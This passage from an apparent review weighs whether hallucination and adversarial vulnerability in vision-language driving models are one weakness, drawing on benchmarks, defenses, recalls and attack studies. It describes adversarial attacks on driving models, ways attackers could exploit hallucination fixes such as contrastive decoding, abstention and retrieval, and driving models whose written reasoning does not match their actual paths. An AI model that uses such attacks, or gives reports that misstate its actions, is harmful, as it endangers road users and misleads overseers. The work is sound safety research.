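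These results moderately support the view that hallucination and adversarial vulnerability are one weakness. They suggest that some hallucinations begin while the model is still processing its input, when it activates concepts that the input does not justify. Suppressing ten of these concepts reduced hallucination, so an attacker who could strengthen them might increase it. But the study did not test any attacks, and most of the variation in the ratings remained unexplained.

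### False reports that a small shift removes

In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) shifted images by a few pixels, cropped, shrank or rotated them, or put a text box on top. They then asked the "adversarial" questions from POPE, a yes-or-no test of whether an object is in an image. The label is misleading here because these questions ask about absent objects that often appear alongside the ones in the picture, and the image changes did not come from an attacker's search.

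Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, answered "no" to nearly every question when shown a blank image. A false "yes" about a photograph therefore had to come from something in the photograph rather than a general habit of agreeing. When the model had reported an absent object, the changes tended to move its answer toward "no", and some of the false reports disappeared.

This result also supports the idea that a single weakness causes both problems. The false reports depended on visual features that a slight shift could destroy, as one would expect of errors at the limit of a model's ability. But correct reports depended on fragile features too. Rotating or shrinking an image mostly turned correct "yes" answers into "no", while cropping it or adding text boxes more often produced new false "yes" answers. Disturbing the camera image would therefore be a poor cure in a car. It might remove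 some phantom pedestrians but make the model miss real ones, and missed cars caused more collisions than phantom cars in the crossing simulation by Nascimento and colleagues.

The wording of a text box mattered more than the area it covered. On SEEDBench, a multiple-choice test about images, a box that named one of the other answers changed the model's choice in 19.2% of cases. Boxes of random characters changed it in 6.4% of cases, and empty boxes in 4.3%. Boxes that named another answer also moved the model's internal vectors about 78% as far as swapping in an unrelated photograph would have, while shifting the image slightly sideways moved them 4% as far. The model often gave the same answer even when its vectors moved, so a test that checks only answers would miss much of the instability.

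Wani and colleagues also found that larger models were no steadier. With the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, at least one of the changes altered the answer for 37.6% of the SEEDBench images. The share was 47.6% with 4 billion parameters and 39.7% with 8 billion, although both larger models gave more correct answers on the original images. The share rose more for Google's Gemma 3, from 47.1% with 4 billion parameters to 67.1% with 12 billion. This supports the case for two separate failures, because a larger model may have a lower average error and yet be more sensitive.

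### Confident errors in sharp places

*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) examines errors it calls stubborn, in which a language model gives the same wrong answer with high confidence whenever it is asked. By the paper's definition, adding random noise to the input also barely changes the output. Such errors seem to count against the view that hallucination and adversarial vulnerability are one weakness, since they do not seem fragile.

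Liew and colleagues suspected that hallucinated answers are also sensitive to small changes in the model's weights. An answer supported by many different training examples should survive such a change, but one memorized from a few odd examples may not. The researchers measured this sensitivity by the curvature of the loss, which describes how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change and is calculated as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. They compared 50 correct and 50 stubbornly wrong answers that Llama-3-8B gave to trivia questions, each with a probability above 80%. The curvature was on average 2.5 times as large for the wrong answers.

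Computing this curvature for every answer would take too long, so their detector estimates it. It adds random noise to the numerical form of the question and compares the gradient g of the model's own answer before and after:

S = ‖g_before‖ · (1 − cos(g_before, g_after))

The cosine is 1 when both gradients point the same way, so a high S means the gradient is large and noise easily changes its direction. The correlation between S and the true curvature was 0.855 across the 100 answers.

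A high score does not necessarily mean an answer is false. Liew and colleagues acknowledge that rare facts, which a model can only learn by rote, may also lie in sharp regions, so their detector could flag them by mistake. Sharpness may therefore indicate little evidence in the training data more than it indicates error. That would fit the theory of Kalai and colleagues, in which the number of facts that appear only once in the training data indicates how many others the model never learned.

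The link to adversarial examples is weaker than it looks, because the curvature concerns the weights and an attacker changes the input. The paper offers a bridge between the two. Suppose noise moves the vector h that enters a weight matrix W by Δh. Then a change in the weights of

ΔW = W Δh hᵀ / ‖h‖²

has the same effect on the output, since ΔW · h = W Δh. This is exact for one multiplication, but for a whole network it is an approximation that holds only for small disturbances. The noise in the main experiments was anything but small. On Llama-3-8B, its overall length was about 14 times that of the original question's vectors. The detector works well in many tests, but this theory does not explain why it works with so much noise.

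The result slightly favors the view that hallucination and adversarial vulnerability are the same weakness. An answer can withstand random noise and still change easily when pushed in one particular direction, and adversarial examples behave the same way. Confirming the connection would require running adversarial attacks on questions with flat answers and questions with sharp ones, then checking whether the sharp answers change first.

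### A remedy that both fields use

Before any of these studies, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering*, made 50 noisy copies of each image and found that about 15% of the vision encoder's features varied a great deal between copies. Noise alone tended to increase hallucination, but averaging the features over several noisy copies reduced it, and using more copies reduced it further.

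Running an encoder many times is slow, so they used 50 example images to calculate the direction in which averaging typically moves the encoder's internal vectors. They then added this fixed direction whenever the model processed a new image. They did something similar for the text, using captions with and without hallucinations. Accuracy on POPE rose from 79.8% to 86.5% for LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, and from 83.5% to 85.2% for Qwen-VL.

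Security researchers use the underlying idea as a defense. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analyzed a classifier that labels many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. They proved that if more than half of the copies get the same label, no change to the image below a certain length can alter the result. Ford and colleagues used the same formula for that length to estimate the distance to the nearest error, about 0.23 in the earlier example. For an ordinary classifier, the formula estimates roughly how far away an attack should succeed, while for the majority vote it gives a distance within which no attack can succeed.

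Averaging over noise can reduce hallucination and block attacks, which is some of the better evidence for a shared cure. But the guarantee against attacks is small. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, an attack that can change each pixel value by up to 4/255 can make a total change about 26 times as large, in Euclidean length, as the guarantee covers. The guarantee also applies only to a vote on labels, so it does not cover the hallucination treatment, which averages features and was evaluated on ordinary hallucination tests.

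### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training, the best-known defense against attacks, is a harder test of the idea of a shared cure. It trains the model's weights to minimize R_adv. In practice, the software attacks each batch of training images with a few steps of projected gradient descent, using the model's current weights, and then adjusts the weights so that the model gives better answers on the attacked images. The attacks therefore change as the model improves.

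Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, measured what this does for vision-language models. They used LLaVA-1.5, which joins a CLIP encoder to a 7-billion-parameter language model, and gave the attacker full access to the model's internals. They scored its captions with CIDEr, which measures overlap with human-written captions. The undefended model averaged 100.3 on ordinary photographs from two collections.

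Their strongest attack had a budget of 8/255. It pushed the model away from several correct captions, then used more precise arithmetic to attack again the images on which this had failed. It cut the undefended model's score to 1.1 and its accuracy on questions about images from 54.5% to zero.

Two earlier defenses, FARE and Sim-CLIP, retrain CLIP on attacked images but keep its output close to the original, so the new encoder fits existing language models. Malik and colleagues dropped this restriction. They took an encoder that other researchers had trained on attacked versions of a very large number of web images, paired with their captions, and connected it to the language model in the usual way. In a second version, they also trained the language model and its connection to the encoder on attacked images.

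| Model | Caption score, ordinary images | Caption score, strongest attack | POPE F1, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 86.35 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 77.06 |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 11.2 | 74.33 |
| Robust encoder | 96.1 | 41.6 | 83.42 |
| Robust encoder, with adversarial training of the language part | 92.1 | 43.5 | 84.80 |

A larger robust encoder reached about 44.2 under the strongest attack, even without the extra training of the language part. These are large improvements, but each of these models still lost more than half of its caption score. The robust models also did much better against attacks meant to force a particular caption, which succeeded almost every time on the undefended model. These attacks are closer to what someone would do to make a driving model report a phantom pedestrian.

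The order of the steps mattered. When the researchers applied adversarial training to a model with the ordinary CLIP encoder, its score on ordinary images dropped from 100.3 to 54.8, and its score under the strongest attack stayed below 1. The language model evidently could not learn to make up for visual features that an attacker can change at will. An encoder trained only on attacked ImageNet images, without captions, also did poorly, scoring 54.3 on ordinary images and 7.3 under attack. When the researchers let the good encoder keep changing during the final training, the score under attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1.

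### Did the training also reduce hallucination?

The last column of the table is the one that matters for a shared cure, and the undefended model still scores best there. Malik and colleagues nevertheless conclude that training for robustness "improves semantic grounding rather than degrading it". That is true compared with FARE and Sim-CLIP, which lost nine and twelve points, but the best version from Malik and colleagues still lost a point and a half compared with the undefended model.

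F1 is also an awkward measure of hallucination, because it combines objects that a model invents with objects that it misses:

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of correct "yes" answers, FP the number of incorrect ones, and FN the number of objects the model missed. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions about objects that are present and 1,000 about objects that are absent. One model misses 200 objects and reports 50 that are absent. Another misses 50 and reports 247 that are absent. Both have an F1 of about 86.5%, although the second reports nearly five times as many absent objects. If these were driving models, the first would overlook more pedestrians and the second would brake more often when no one was there.

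The F1 score could therefore stay almost the same even if the model's errors change. Adversarial training discourages a model from relying on fragile features, and Wani and colleagues found that such features supported both false and correct reports. If the training removes them, a model might report fewer nonexistent objects but miss more real ones. Counting the two errors separately would show whether this happened.

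The last two rows of the table give the cleanest comparison because both models use the same encoder. Adding adversarial training of the language part raised the caption score under attack by 1.9 and the POPE score by 1.4. Ordinary captions got worse, so the POPE gain was not part of a general improvement in describing images. This points to a shared cure, but the effect is small.

*Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) combines the same two methods, large-scale adversarial pretraining and adversarial instruction tuning, and reports fewer hallucinations than its baselines. This seems to contradict the table, but much of the conflict comes from the choice of baseline. The best model of Malik and colleagues also scores almost eight points higher than FARE on POPE, though slightly lower than an undefended model. Early defenses damaged ordinary vision so much that a better defense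 can reduce hallucination simply by doing less damage.

A carmaker would mostly care about the comparison with an undefended model, since that is what it would otherwise use. That comparison suggests that hallucination and adversarial vulnerability are separate failures. The training raised the caption score under attack about fortyfold but barely changed the ordinary POPE score. If one weakness caused both problems, such a large improvement should have had a clearer effect on hallucination. The two could still share a cause, since the repair is far from complete and F1 may be too crude to detect the benefit, but evidence for a shared cure is missing.

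### Hallucination repairs against a prepared attacker

The reverse question is whether methods that reduce hallucination also protect against attacks. Developers usually test these methods on ordinary inputs. A security engineer would want to test them against attackers who know the methods are in use and plan around them.

A simple defense in the paper by Malik and colleagues illustrates the difference. They added random noise to each image before an undefended model processed it. When the attacker did not expect the noise, scores on attacked images rose from near zero to about the level of the robust models, and scores on ordinary images fell only slightly. The noise partly undid the attack's effect on the encoder. Without noise, the encoder's outputs for the attacked and clean versions of an image had a similarity of 0.53, where 1 would mean the same direction. Strong noise raised the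 similarity to 0.71. The defense still helped a good deal when the attacker prepared for noise by optimizing the attack over many noisy copies at once. But the researchers acknowledge that it does not protect against an attacker who knows everything about the defense and adapts fully to it.

Warnings in the prompt did worse. An earlier study had reported that vision-language models resist attacks better if the prompt mentions that the image may have been manipulated. When Malik and colleagues repeated the test with their strongest attack, the warnings barely helped an undefended model, though they helped the robust models a little.

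**Contrastive decoding** is a popular treatment for object hallucination that needs no new training. The model processes the real image and a distorted version of it, and each possible next word w gets two raw scores, ℓ_real(w) and ℓ_distorted(w). The software combines them:

ℓ(w) = (1 + α) · ℓ_real(w) − α · ℓ_distorted(w)

A word that scores well even when the image is unreadable probably gets its score from patterns learned in training, so the subtraction lowers it relative to words that depend more on the image. Suppose a model scores "pedestrian" at 2.0 and "post" at 1.8 for a foggy crossing. With the distorted image, "pedestrian" still scores 1.9, but "post" drops to 0.8. For α = 1, the combined scores are 2.1 for "pedestrian" and 2.8 for "post", so the model correctly reports a post.

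Even on ordinary images, some of the reported benefits are doubtful. *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares several versions of contrastive decoding on yes-or-no questions about objects. Without contrastive decoding, the model falsely answered "yes" to 8.11% of the questions about absent objects. With VCD, a version that distorts the image, the share rose to 10.36%, yet overall accuracy did not fall, because the model also said "yes" more often when the object was there. Another version, SID, had the highest accuracy but still invented more objects than the model did without contrastive decoding. With AvisC, the model found more of the objects that were present and invented fewer. Chen and colleagues also found that a filter used in many of these methods, which discards unlikely words before the model chooses one, reduces hallucination without any change to the contrast itself.

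Their tests did not include an attacker, but the formula suggests that contrastive decoding could make some attacks worse. It favors words that depend on details of the real image, and an adversarial pattern is such a detail. Suppose an attack raises the score of "pedestrian" to 3.0, while "post" scores 2.5. Distorting the image destroys the pattern, and the scores fall to 1.0 for "pedestrian" and 1.5 for "post". The combined scores are then 5.0 and 3.5, so the lead of "pedestrian" grows from 0.5 to 1.5. Whether this happens in practice depends on the kind of distortion, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that a hallucination treatment is harmless under attack.

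**Uncertainty checks** can miss errors that a model repeats consistently. One common check asks the model the same question several times and measures how much the meanings of the answers differ. Liew and colleagues tested this check on errors where the answers agree. For Llama-2 on one set of questions, it was not much better than guessing. Given one right and one wrong answer, it identified the wrong one 58% of the time, compared with 74% for their gradient method. On some other question sets, the two methods scored nearly the same.

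An attacker can also produce confident errors on purpose, as Goodfellow and colleagues did with handwritten digits. The gradient method does not use confidence directly, but an attacker with access to the model could search for an input that causes an error while keeping the score S low. Liew and colleagues tested the method only on ordinary errors.

**Retrieval** gives the model documents to base its answer on, which helps when the problem is missing knowledge. It depends on the model following the documents and on the documents being right. Sharma and colleagues showed that just rewording a question can make a model much less faithful to the text it is given, so an attack could stop the model from following the documents. An attacker who can change the documents can also make them wrong. For example, a car that looks up the speed limit in an online map will no longer invent a limit, but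 it will repeat a false one that somebody has entered. Retrieval is also little help with the phantom pedestrian, because no document records who is on the crossing now.

**Abstention** can keep a model from guessing, but it also depends on confidence, which an attacker may be able to raise. If a car slows down or stops whenever the model's confidence is low, an attacker can stop it by lowering the model's confidence that the crossing is clear, without creating a convincing pedestrian. A stricter confidence threshold would prevent more hallucinated pedestrians in ordinary traffic but would also make this attack easier.

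## How often driving models hallucinate

Driving models have no single hallucination rate, because the rate depends on the images, the questions and what counts as a false report, and published tests differ on all three. Most of these tests ask a vision-language model questions without having it drive. Fewer studies examine how false reports affect the path a model chooses. Evidence from public roads comes mostly from complaints, investigations and recalls, which describe what a car did but often don't establish the cause.

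### Answers without an image

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduced DriveBench, which later tests still use as a reference. DriveBench uses 200 moments from DriveLM, a set of driving questions based on a public collection of recorded drives called nuScenes. It has 17 settings: the original images, 15 damaged versions with effects such as fog, snow, motion blur and water on the lens, and a text-only version in which every image is black. Its 19,200 images and 20,498 questions all come from those 200 moments, and the main comparison uses 1,261 questions.

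The tests covered GPT-4o, nine open general-purpose models and two models trained for driving. GPT-3.5 graded the answers from 0 to 100. When GPT-4o was given black images, its score on planning questions fell only from 75.75 to 73.21, and its score for predicting the car's own steering and speed rose from 45.40 to 50.03.

The grader also gave credit for good explanations, so multiple-choice accuracy is a cleaner measure. Each question in this table asks what another road user is doing and offers three answers, so guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

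| Tested on perception questions | Correct with images (%) | Correct with black images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 93.3 | – |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 59.0 | 56.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 60.0 | 23.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 |

For the first four models, the images made almost no difference. The questions state which camera recorded the object and where it is in the frame, which is often enough for a good guess. Guessing was also easy in the original DriveLM data, where "going straight" was the right answer to 78.6% of the questions about the car's own behavior. Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers to remove this shortcut, but other shortcuts evidently remained.

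The paper describes the small effect of removing the images as a trend across models and tasks, but its figures are more mixed. LLaVA-NeXT fell to about the level of guessing, and Phi-3 and the larger Qwen2-VL fell well below it. Guessing gets a third of the answers right, so Phi-3's score of 17.5% suggests that it often declined to choose. That is the right response to a black image, but the test counts it as an error, so a low score without images may be a better sign than a high one.

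Even GPT-4o's correct answers about black images are hallucinations, much like the descriptions of missing photographs that Asadi and colleagues collected. Damaged images are a more realistic test for a car. Human accuracy fell sharply on them, while most models' scores hardly changed, probably because the models had made little use of the images.

Some models could recognize the damage without acting on it. The smaller LLaVA-1.5 named the weather effect correctly in 69.7% of cases but answered "going ahead" whatever the image showed. Other models became cautious only when the question mentioned the damage, a hint they would not get in a car. With this hint, LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy fell by about 20 points, partly because it began to say that it could not tell.

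### Noticing that evidence is missing

*Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) introduces DriveAnswer, a benchmark of 20,151 questions, each in two versions. The first includes images that support an answer. The second withholds something essential, such as the earlier frames or another camera view, and the benchmark credits abstaining as the right response. The object in question often remains visible in the second version. For example, a single frame can show a car clearly without showing whether it is moving.

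They ran five open models on 2,830 of these pairs, which came from 38 scenes. A model passes a pair only if it answers the first version correctly and abstains on the second.

| Model | Correct with enough evidence (%) | Answered without enough evidence (%) | Passed the pair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (12B) | 67 | 30 | 44 |
| Qwen3-VL (8B) | 55 | 51 | 17 |
| InternVL3.5 (8B) | 55 | 56 | 14 |
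| Molmo2-ER | 54 | 59 | 14 |
| LLaVA-OneVision (7B) | 39 | 71 | 9 |

The third column comes closest to a hallucination rate, but it applies only to questions that cannot be answered from the images. On questions about motion, Qwen3-VL answered 83% correctly when it had the earlier frames but passed only 1% of the pairs, because it almost always gave an answer even without those frames.

After Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das gave Gemma and Qwen a modest amount of fine-tuning on similar pairs from other scenes, the share of questions that the models answered without enough evidence fell sharply, to 0.4% for Gemma and 1.7% for Qwen. The models then passed 81% and 83% of the pairs, respectively. Training them to locate the relevant objects improved these scores only slightly but made the models much better at pointing to the evidence behind an answer.

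It is less clear how much of this improvement would carry over to real driving. The training and test questions came from the same dataset and procedure, and all the images were undamaged. The models learned to notice a missing frame or camera view, but recognizing that fog hides something may take a different skill.

In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) added artificial glare, fog, motion blur and lens obstructions to images from four driving question sets. They tested five models of 10 billion parameters or fewer, including Alpamayo 1.5, and also measured the models' confidence. The team includes two researchers at Mercedes-Benz.

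The effect of damaging the images depended on the questions. On questions from French driving theory tests, accuracy rarely changed by more than two points. On nuScenes questions, which ask about particular objects, glare lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.5 from 42.1% to 29.5% and that of Alpamayo from 50.0% to 45.1%. DriveFusionQA, a small model trained for driving questions, scored slightly higher with damaged images than with clean ones.

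Confidence did not fall with accuracy. Qwen3.5's calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, grew from 49.5 points on clean images to 63.4 in glare. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 92% on clean images and 93% in glare. A car that slows down when its model becomes unsure would not have reacted to the glare, even though the model was wrong about 70% of the time.

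Mammen and colleagues also tried Visual Evidence Augmentation, a method that uses the model's attention to strengthen the relevant parts of the image. It raised Alpamayo's accuracy by 7.4 points on the theory tests and 8.0 on the nuScenes questions, but lowered it by 4.1 on a test of distances and directions. Gemma lost 12 points on a test of spatial reasoning, which is only six answers on a 50-question test. The researchers point out that the method cannot supply information about motion that the images lack.

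### Real fog and snow

*ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings from real fog, rain, sleet and snow, rather than clear photographs with fog added by software. The recordings include synchronized camera, lidar and radar data. The benchmark has more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions, made from about 1,300 test frames. The questions cover how well each sensor can detect a given object, where objects are, what is dangerous and what the car should do.

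| Model | How well sensors detect objects (%) | Choosing a cautious action (%) | Identifying the risk (%) | Judging whether a path is safe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41.9 | 92.2 | 53.3 | 54.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.7 | 99.8 | 68.3 | 72.3 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 14.3 | 99.6 | 56.8 | 42.5 |

The models almost always chose the cautious action, but were much worse at finding the danger or judging whether a path was safe. Yan and colleagues conclude that the models have learned to act cautiously but can't identify what is risky. A simpler explanation is that the cautious answer is usually right in this part of the test, so a model can score well by always choosing it. A car that always chose the cautious action would brake for many harmless things.

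Yan and colleagues' figures only weakly support their further claim that performance degrades in bad weather. Questions about what each sensor can detect were hard in any weather. GPT-5 scored 39.6% on them in normal weather, 37.8% in fog and 53.6% in sleet, while Gemini scored 56.2% in normal weather and 57.4% in fog.

Two features of the design make the comparison between models less fair. Gemini 3.1 Pro helped refine the labels and questions, which may have favored it, although people checked them afterward. The models also received lidar and radar data as overhead pictures of the road. Alpamayo, which normally works from camera images, scored 6% on lidar questions and 4% on radar questions. Scores that low suggest a problem with the pictures or the answer format, so they are weak evidence of how Alpamayo drives.

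To test a remedy, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL on normal weather and then rewarded correct answers in bad weather. Its score rose from 43.7% to 65.3% on what the sensors can detect, and from 52.2% to 99.0% on judging paths. These gains mostly disappeared on other data. On DriveBench's perception questions with artificial fog, the trained model scored 43.0% and the original 41.5%, so much of the improvement was probably specific to this benchmark's questions and recordings.

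### Choosing the most typical description

Another remedy leaves the models unchanged and compares their descriptions of the same scene. Long, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, start from the idea that accurate descriptions resemble one another, while each invented detail tends to be different. They convert every description into a vector and stack the vectors as the rows of a matrix M. They then split the matrix into two parts:

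M = R + E

R is the lowest-rank matrix that keeps 95% of the variation in M. It represents what the descriptions have in common. E is the remainder. The method scores description i by the length of row i of E and selects the description with the lowest score.

The researchers tested this on 300 nuScenes images with three small models. To provoke hallucinations, they shrank the images from 1600 by 900 pixels to about 400 by 300 and set the models to give varied answers. Under these conditions, 71% to 80% of the individual models' descriptions were free of hallucinations. Choosing among ten descriptions from the same model raised this to between 73% and 81%. Choosing among descriptions from all three models raised it to 87%, compared with 79% to 82% when the models revised their descriptions in a debate.

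Long and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when all the models hallucinate the same object. It may also reject a true detail that only one model detected. If only one of ten descriptions mentions a child behind a parked van, the method treats the child as an outlier. Speed is another obstacle. The method takes 0.84 seconds per scene, about half as long as the fastest debate, but a car at 50 kilometers an hour travels almost 12 meters in that time.

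### From an invented speed bump to a stationary car

A model's wrong answer to a test question does not show that the car would brake. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study from Uber, examined the reasoning that three vision-language-action models, ORION and two versions of Alpamayo (R1 and 1.5), wrote while driving in the CARLA simulator. Three language models labeled each text by majority vote, and human reviewers who checked 200 samples agreed with the labels almost perfectly.

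In scenes with a pedestrian, ORION's reasoning mentioned things that were not there 60% to 72% of the time, compared with 3% to 21% for the Alpamayo models. This is surprising because ORION was trained in the simulator that produced the scenes, while Alpamayo was trained on real roads. A model that often invents things can also miss people who are there. When a pedestrian stood in the car's lane 10 to 20 meters ahead, ORION mentioned the person in 25% of cases and Alpamayo 1.5 in 76%.

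On a simulated residential street without traffic, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four trials and hallucinated obstacles such as speed bumps and animals in its written reasoning. The model had trained on real video, which differs from the simulator's images. The part of the model that generates the car's path uses both the image features and the internal vectors of the written reasoning, so the false text could influence the path.

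To test whether the text mattered, the researchers replaced it with an instruction to accelerate, and the car then completed the route in every trial. This is good evidence that the reasoning can control the car. The evidence that the invented speed bump caused the delay would be stronger if the car had also completed the route with a neutral text, because an instruction to accelerate might override other causes of the delay.

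False text can also make the model brake unnecessarily. When the researchers inserted text about a nonexistent car on an empty city road, Alpamayo traveled 20.1 meters less over 5.9 seconds than it otherwise would have. Text about a nonexistent pedestrian reduced that distance by 14.9 meters. Reinserting the model's own text in the same way did not change its predicted path, so the procedure itself did not cause the braking.

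ORION also responded to inserted text, but the text's meaning had little effect. Text that had accompanied real braking shortened the predicted distance the car would travel in three seconds by 0.44 meters on average, while the same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 meters. Repeating the word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 meters. A hallucinated pedestrian in ORION's reasoning is therefore a poor predictor of what the car will do.

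### Whether the path matches the stated reasoning

Driving companies present written reasoning as a way to understand a car's decisions. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports that using reinforcement learning to reward the model for matching its actions to its written reasoning raised the consistency between them by 37%. That figure does not show how often the two match.

Later independent measurements are less favorable. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) changed the meaning of a model's reasoning while keeping the images the same. They measured how far the model's path moved, subtracted the effect of a paraphrase, and compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras. Changing the meaning moved Alpamayo 1.5's path 14% to 19% as far as blanking the cameras did. The older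 Alpamayo R1 responded less consistently. AutoVLA, a model from another group, reacted more to whether any text was present than to most changes in the text's content.

They also checked whether, when a model announced a move to the left or right, the car ended up on that side. With AutoVLA, it did in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset and 66 of 74 on another. With Alpamayo 1.5, it did in only 71 of 155, which is no better than chance, so the announcement gave almost no information about where the car would be. The measurement may explain part of this result, because Alpamayo often announces a small nudge within its lane, and on a road that bends right, a car that nudges left can still end up to the right of where it started.

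In a further test, Manalu and colleagues edited images to remove an object that the reasoning had cited. The new reasoning never mentioned the removed object, which suggests that these references had depended on something in the images. But the path did not always change when the reasoning did. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning first described a nudge to the right because of a stopped truck. With the truck removed, the reasoning described a nudge to the left because of another vehicle, but the path stayed about the same.

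In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) compared the text that driving models wrote with the paths they planned in rare situations such as accidents, road closures and construction zones. They checked four steering and acceleration actions in each text. Depending on the model, at least one action did not match the planned path in 50% to 97% of scenes. Alpamayo 2 planned the best paths of the ten models, but all four of its actions matched in only 14% of scenes. Requiring all four to match is a strict standard, and on average 56% of its stated actions matched.

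When text and path disagreed, eight of the ten models would usually have done better to follow the text. The exceptions were the two Alpamayo models, whose paths were better than their stated plans. Hiding the reasoning from the part of Alpamayo 2 that generates the path slightly reduced the average error, from 2.51 meters to 2.44. If the path depends so little on the text, errors in the text may do no harm, but accurate text is also little reassurance about the path.

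In *CausalDriveBench* (2026), Alpamayo 1.5 produced nearly the same path for the same scene whether the inserted text called for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration. This contradicts the Uber study, in which a false sentence about a car made the same model brake.

The studies used different images, which may explain some of the conflict. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues point out that unfamiliar simulator images probably weaken Alpamayo's vision, and they treat their effects as an upper limit. Manalu and colleagues used real recordings of the kind Alpamayo was built for and found a smaller effect. If text has more influence when the images are hard to interpret, written hallucinations would matter most in fog or glare, where hallucinations may also be more likely. But *CausalDriveBench* found no influence of the text on Alpamayo even without images, which this explanation can't account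 for, so the question remains open.

A car could also compare its reasoning with its path while driving. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies monitors that do this. Such a monitor could catch a car that keeps going after its reasoning called for a stop. It would miss a hallucinated pedestrian if the car braked in response, because the reasoning and the path would agree.

### Complaints, investigations and recalls

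In February 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation of phantom braking in Tesla's 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y. It had received 354 complaints in nine months about cars that braked unexpectedly at highway speed while driver assistance was on. The evaluation covered an estimated 416,000 cars, so there was about one complaint for every 1,200 cars. This ratio is not a hallucination rate, because many drivers never report such an event and some complaints may describe braking for something real that the driver overlooked.

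The complaints also do not show what the software detected. A car may brake because its model detected an obstacle that wasn't there or because it misjudged the speed or position of a real vehicle. In October 2021, for example, Tesla recalled 11,704 cars after a software update led to false collision warnings and emergency braking. Tesla's recall report traced the problem to a lost connection between two onboard chips, which made the neural networks that process video run irregularly and compute wrong speeds for real vehicles.

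Phantom braking also predates transformers in cars. In the same month as the Tesla evaluation, NHTSA opened one into Honda's automatic emergency braking, after 278 complaints about CR-Vs from model years 2017 to 2019 and Accords from 2018 and 2019. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the next stage of an investigation, in April 2024. Missy Cummings counts phantom braking as hallucination, but the Honda cases cannot be evidence about transformers, because Honda built all of these cars before the first vision transformer appeared in 2020.

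The opposite error, failing to respond to something real, led to another investigation of Tesla in October 2024, when NHTSA began examining its "Full Self-Driving" system after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. Researchers imitate such conditions by adding glare and fog to test images. The crashes alone do not show whether the system failed to detect the hazard, detected it too late or chose the wrong response.

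Waymo's 2026 recalls over flooded lanes and closed construction zones also concern real hazards. The software may have made a recognition error, such as mistaking the water for wet asphalt or failing to recognize that a lane was closed, or it may have detected the water or the barriers and driven on, which would be a planning error. Knowing that a car was in a flooded lane is not enough to determine which part of Waymo's system failed.

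## What attacks on driving models have achieved

Researchers who stage an attack know what they did to the car, while complaints and recalls often leave the cause of a problem unclear. But the researchers usually don't know whether the attack would work on a car in traffic. Most attack experiments alter stored images. Fewer let a simulated car respond to the altered images, and only a handful use a physical vehicle, even a small-scale one.

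### Altered images

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, attacked DriveLM and Dolphins, two models that answer questions about driving scenes. They had full access to both models. Their attack, ADvLM, looks for one visual pattern that works across several phrasings of an instruction and several frames, because people word the same instruction differently and the view changes as a car moves. It lowered DriveLM's overall test score from 56.6 to 39.6 and Dolphins' from 42.6 to 33.0.

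The attack was much weaker without full access to the target model. Patterns made on Dolphins lowered DriveLM's score by 7.5 points instead of 17, and patterns made on DriveLM lowered Dolphins' score by 3.1 points instead of 9.6. The attack also weakened when questions were rephrased, although it was designed to handle rephrasing. When the researchers averaged DriveLM's results over five versions of each question, the drop with full access shrank from 17 points to 6.6. For ordinary projected gradient descent, which is not designed to handle rephrasing, it shrank from 14.1 points to 1.7.

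*Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents CAD, a later attack by several of the same researchers. CAD uses publicly available models as stand-ins for the target. It alters an image so that the stand-ins match it to a false description of the scene, such as one in which a red light is green. The attack lowered Dolphins' score from 44.9 to 34.7 and DriveLM's from 53.6 to 46.3. GPT-4o, whose internals are secret, had the largest drop, from 47.6 to 33.9.

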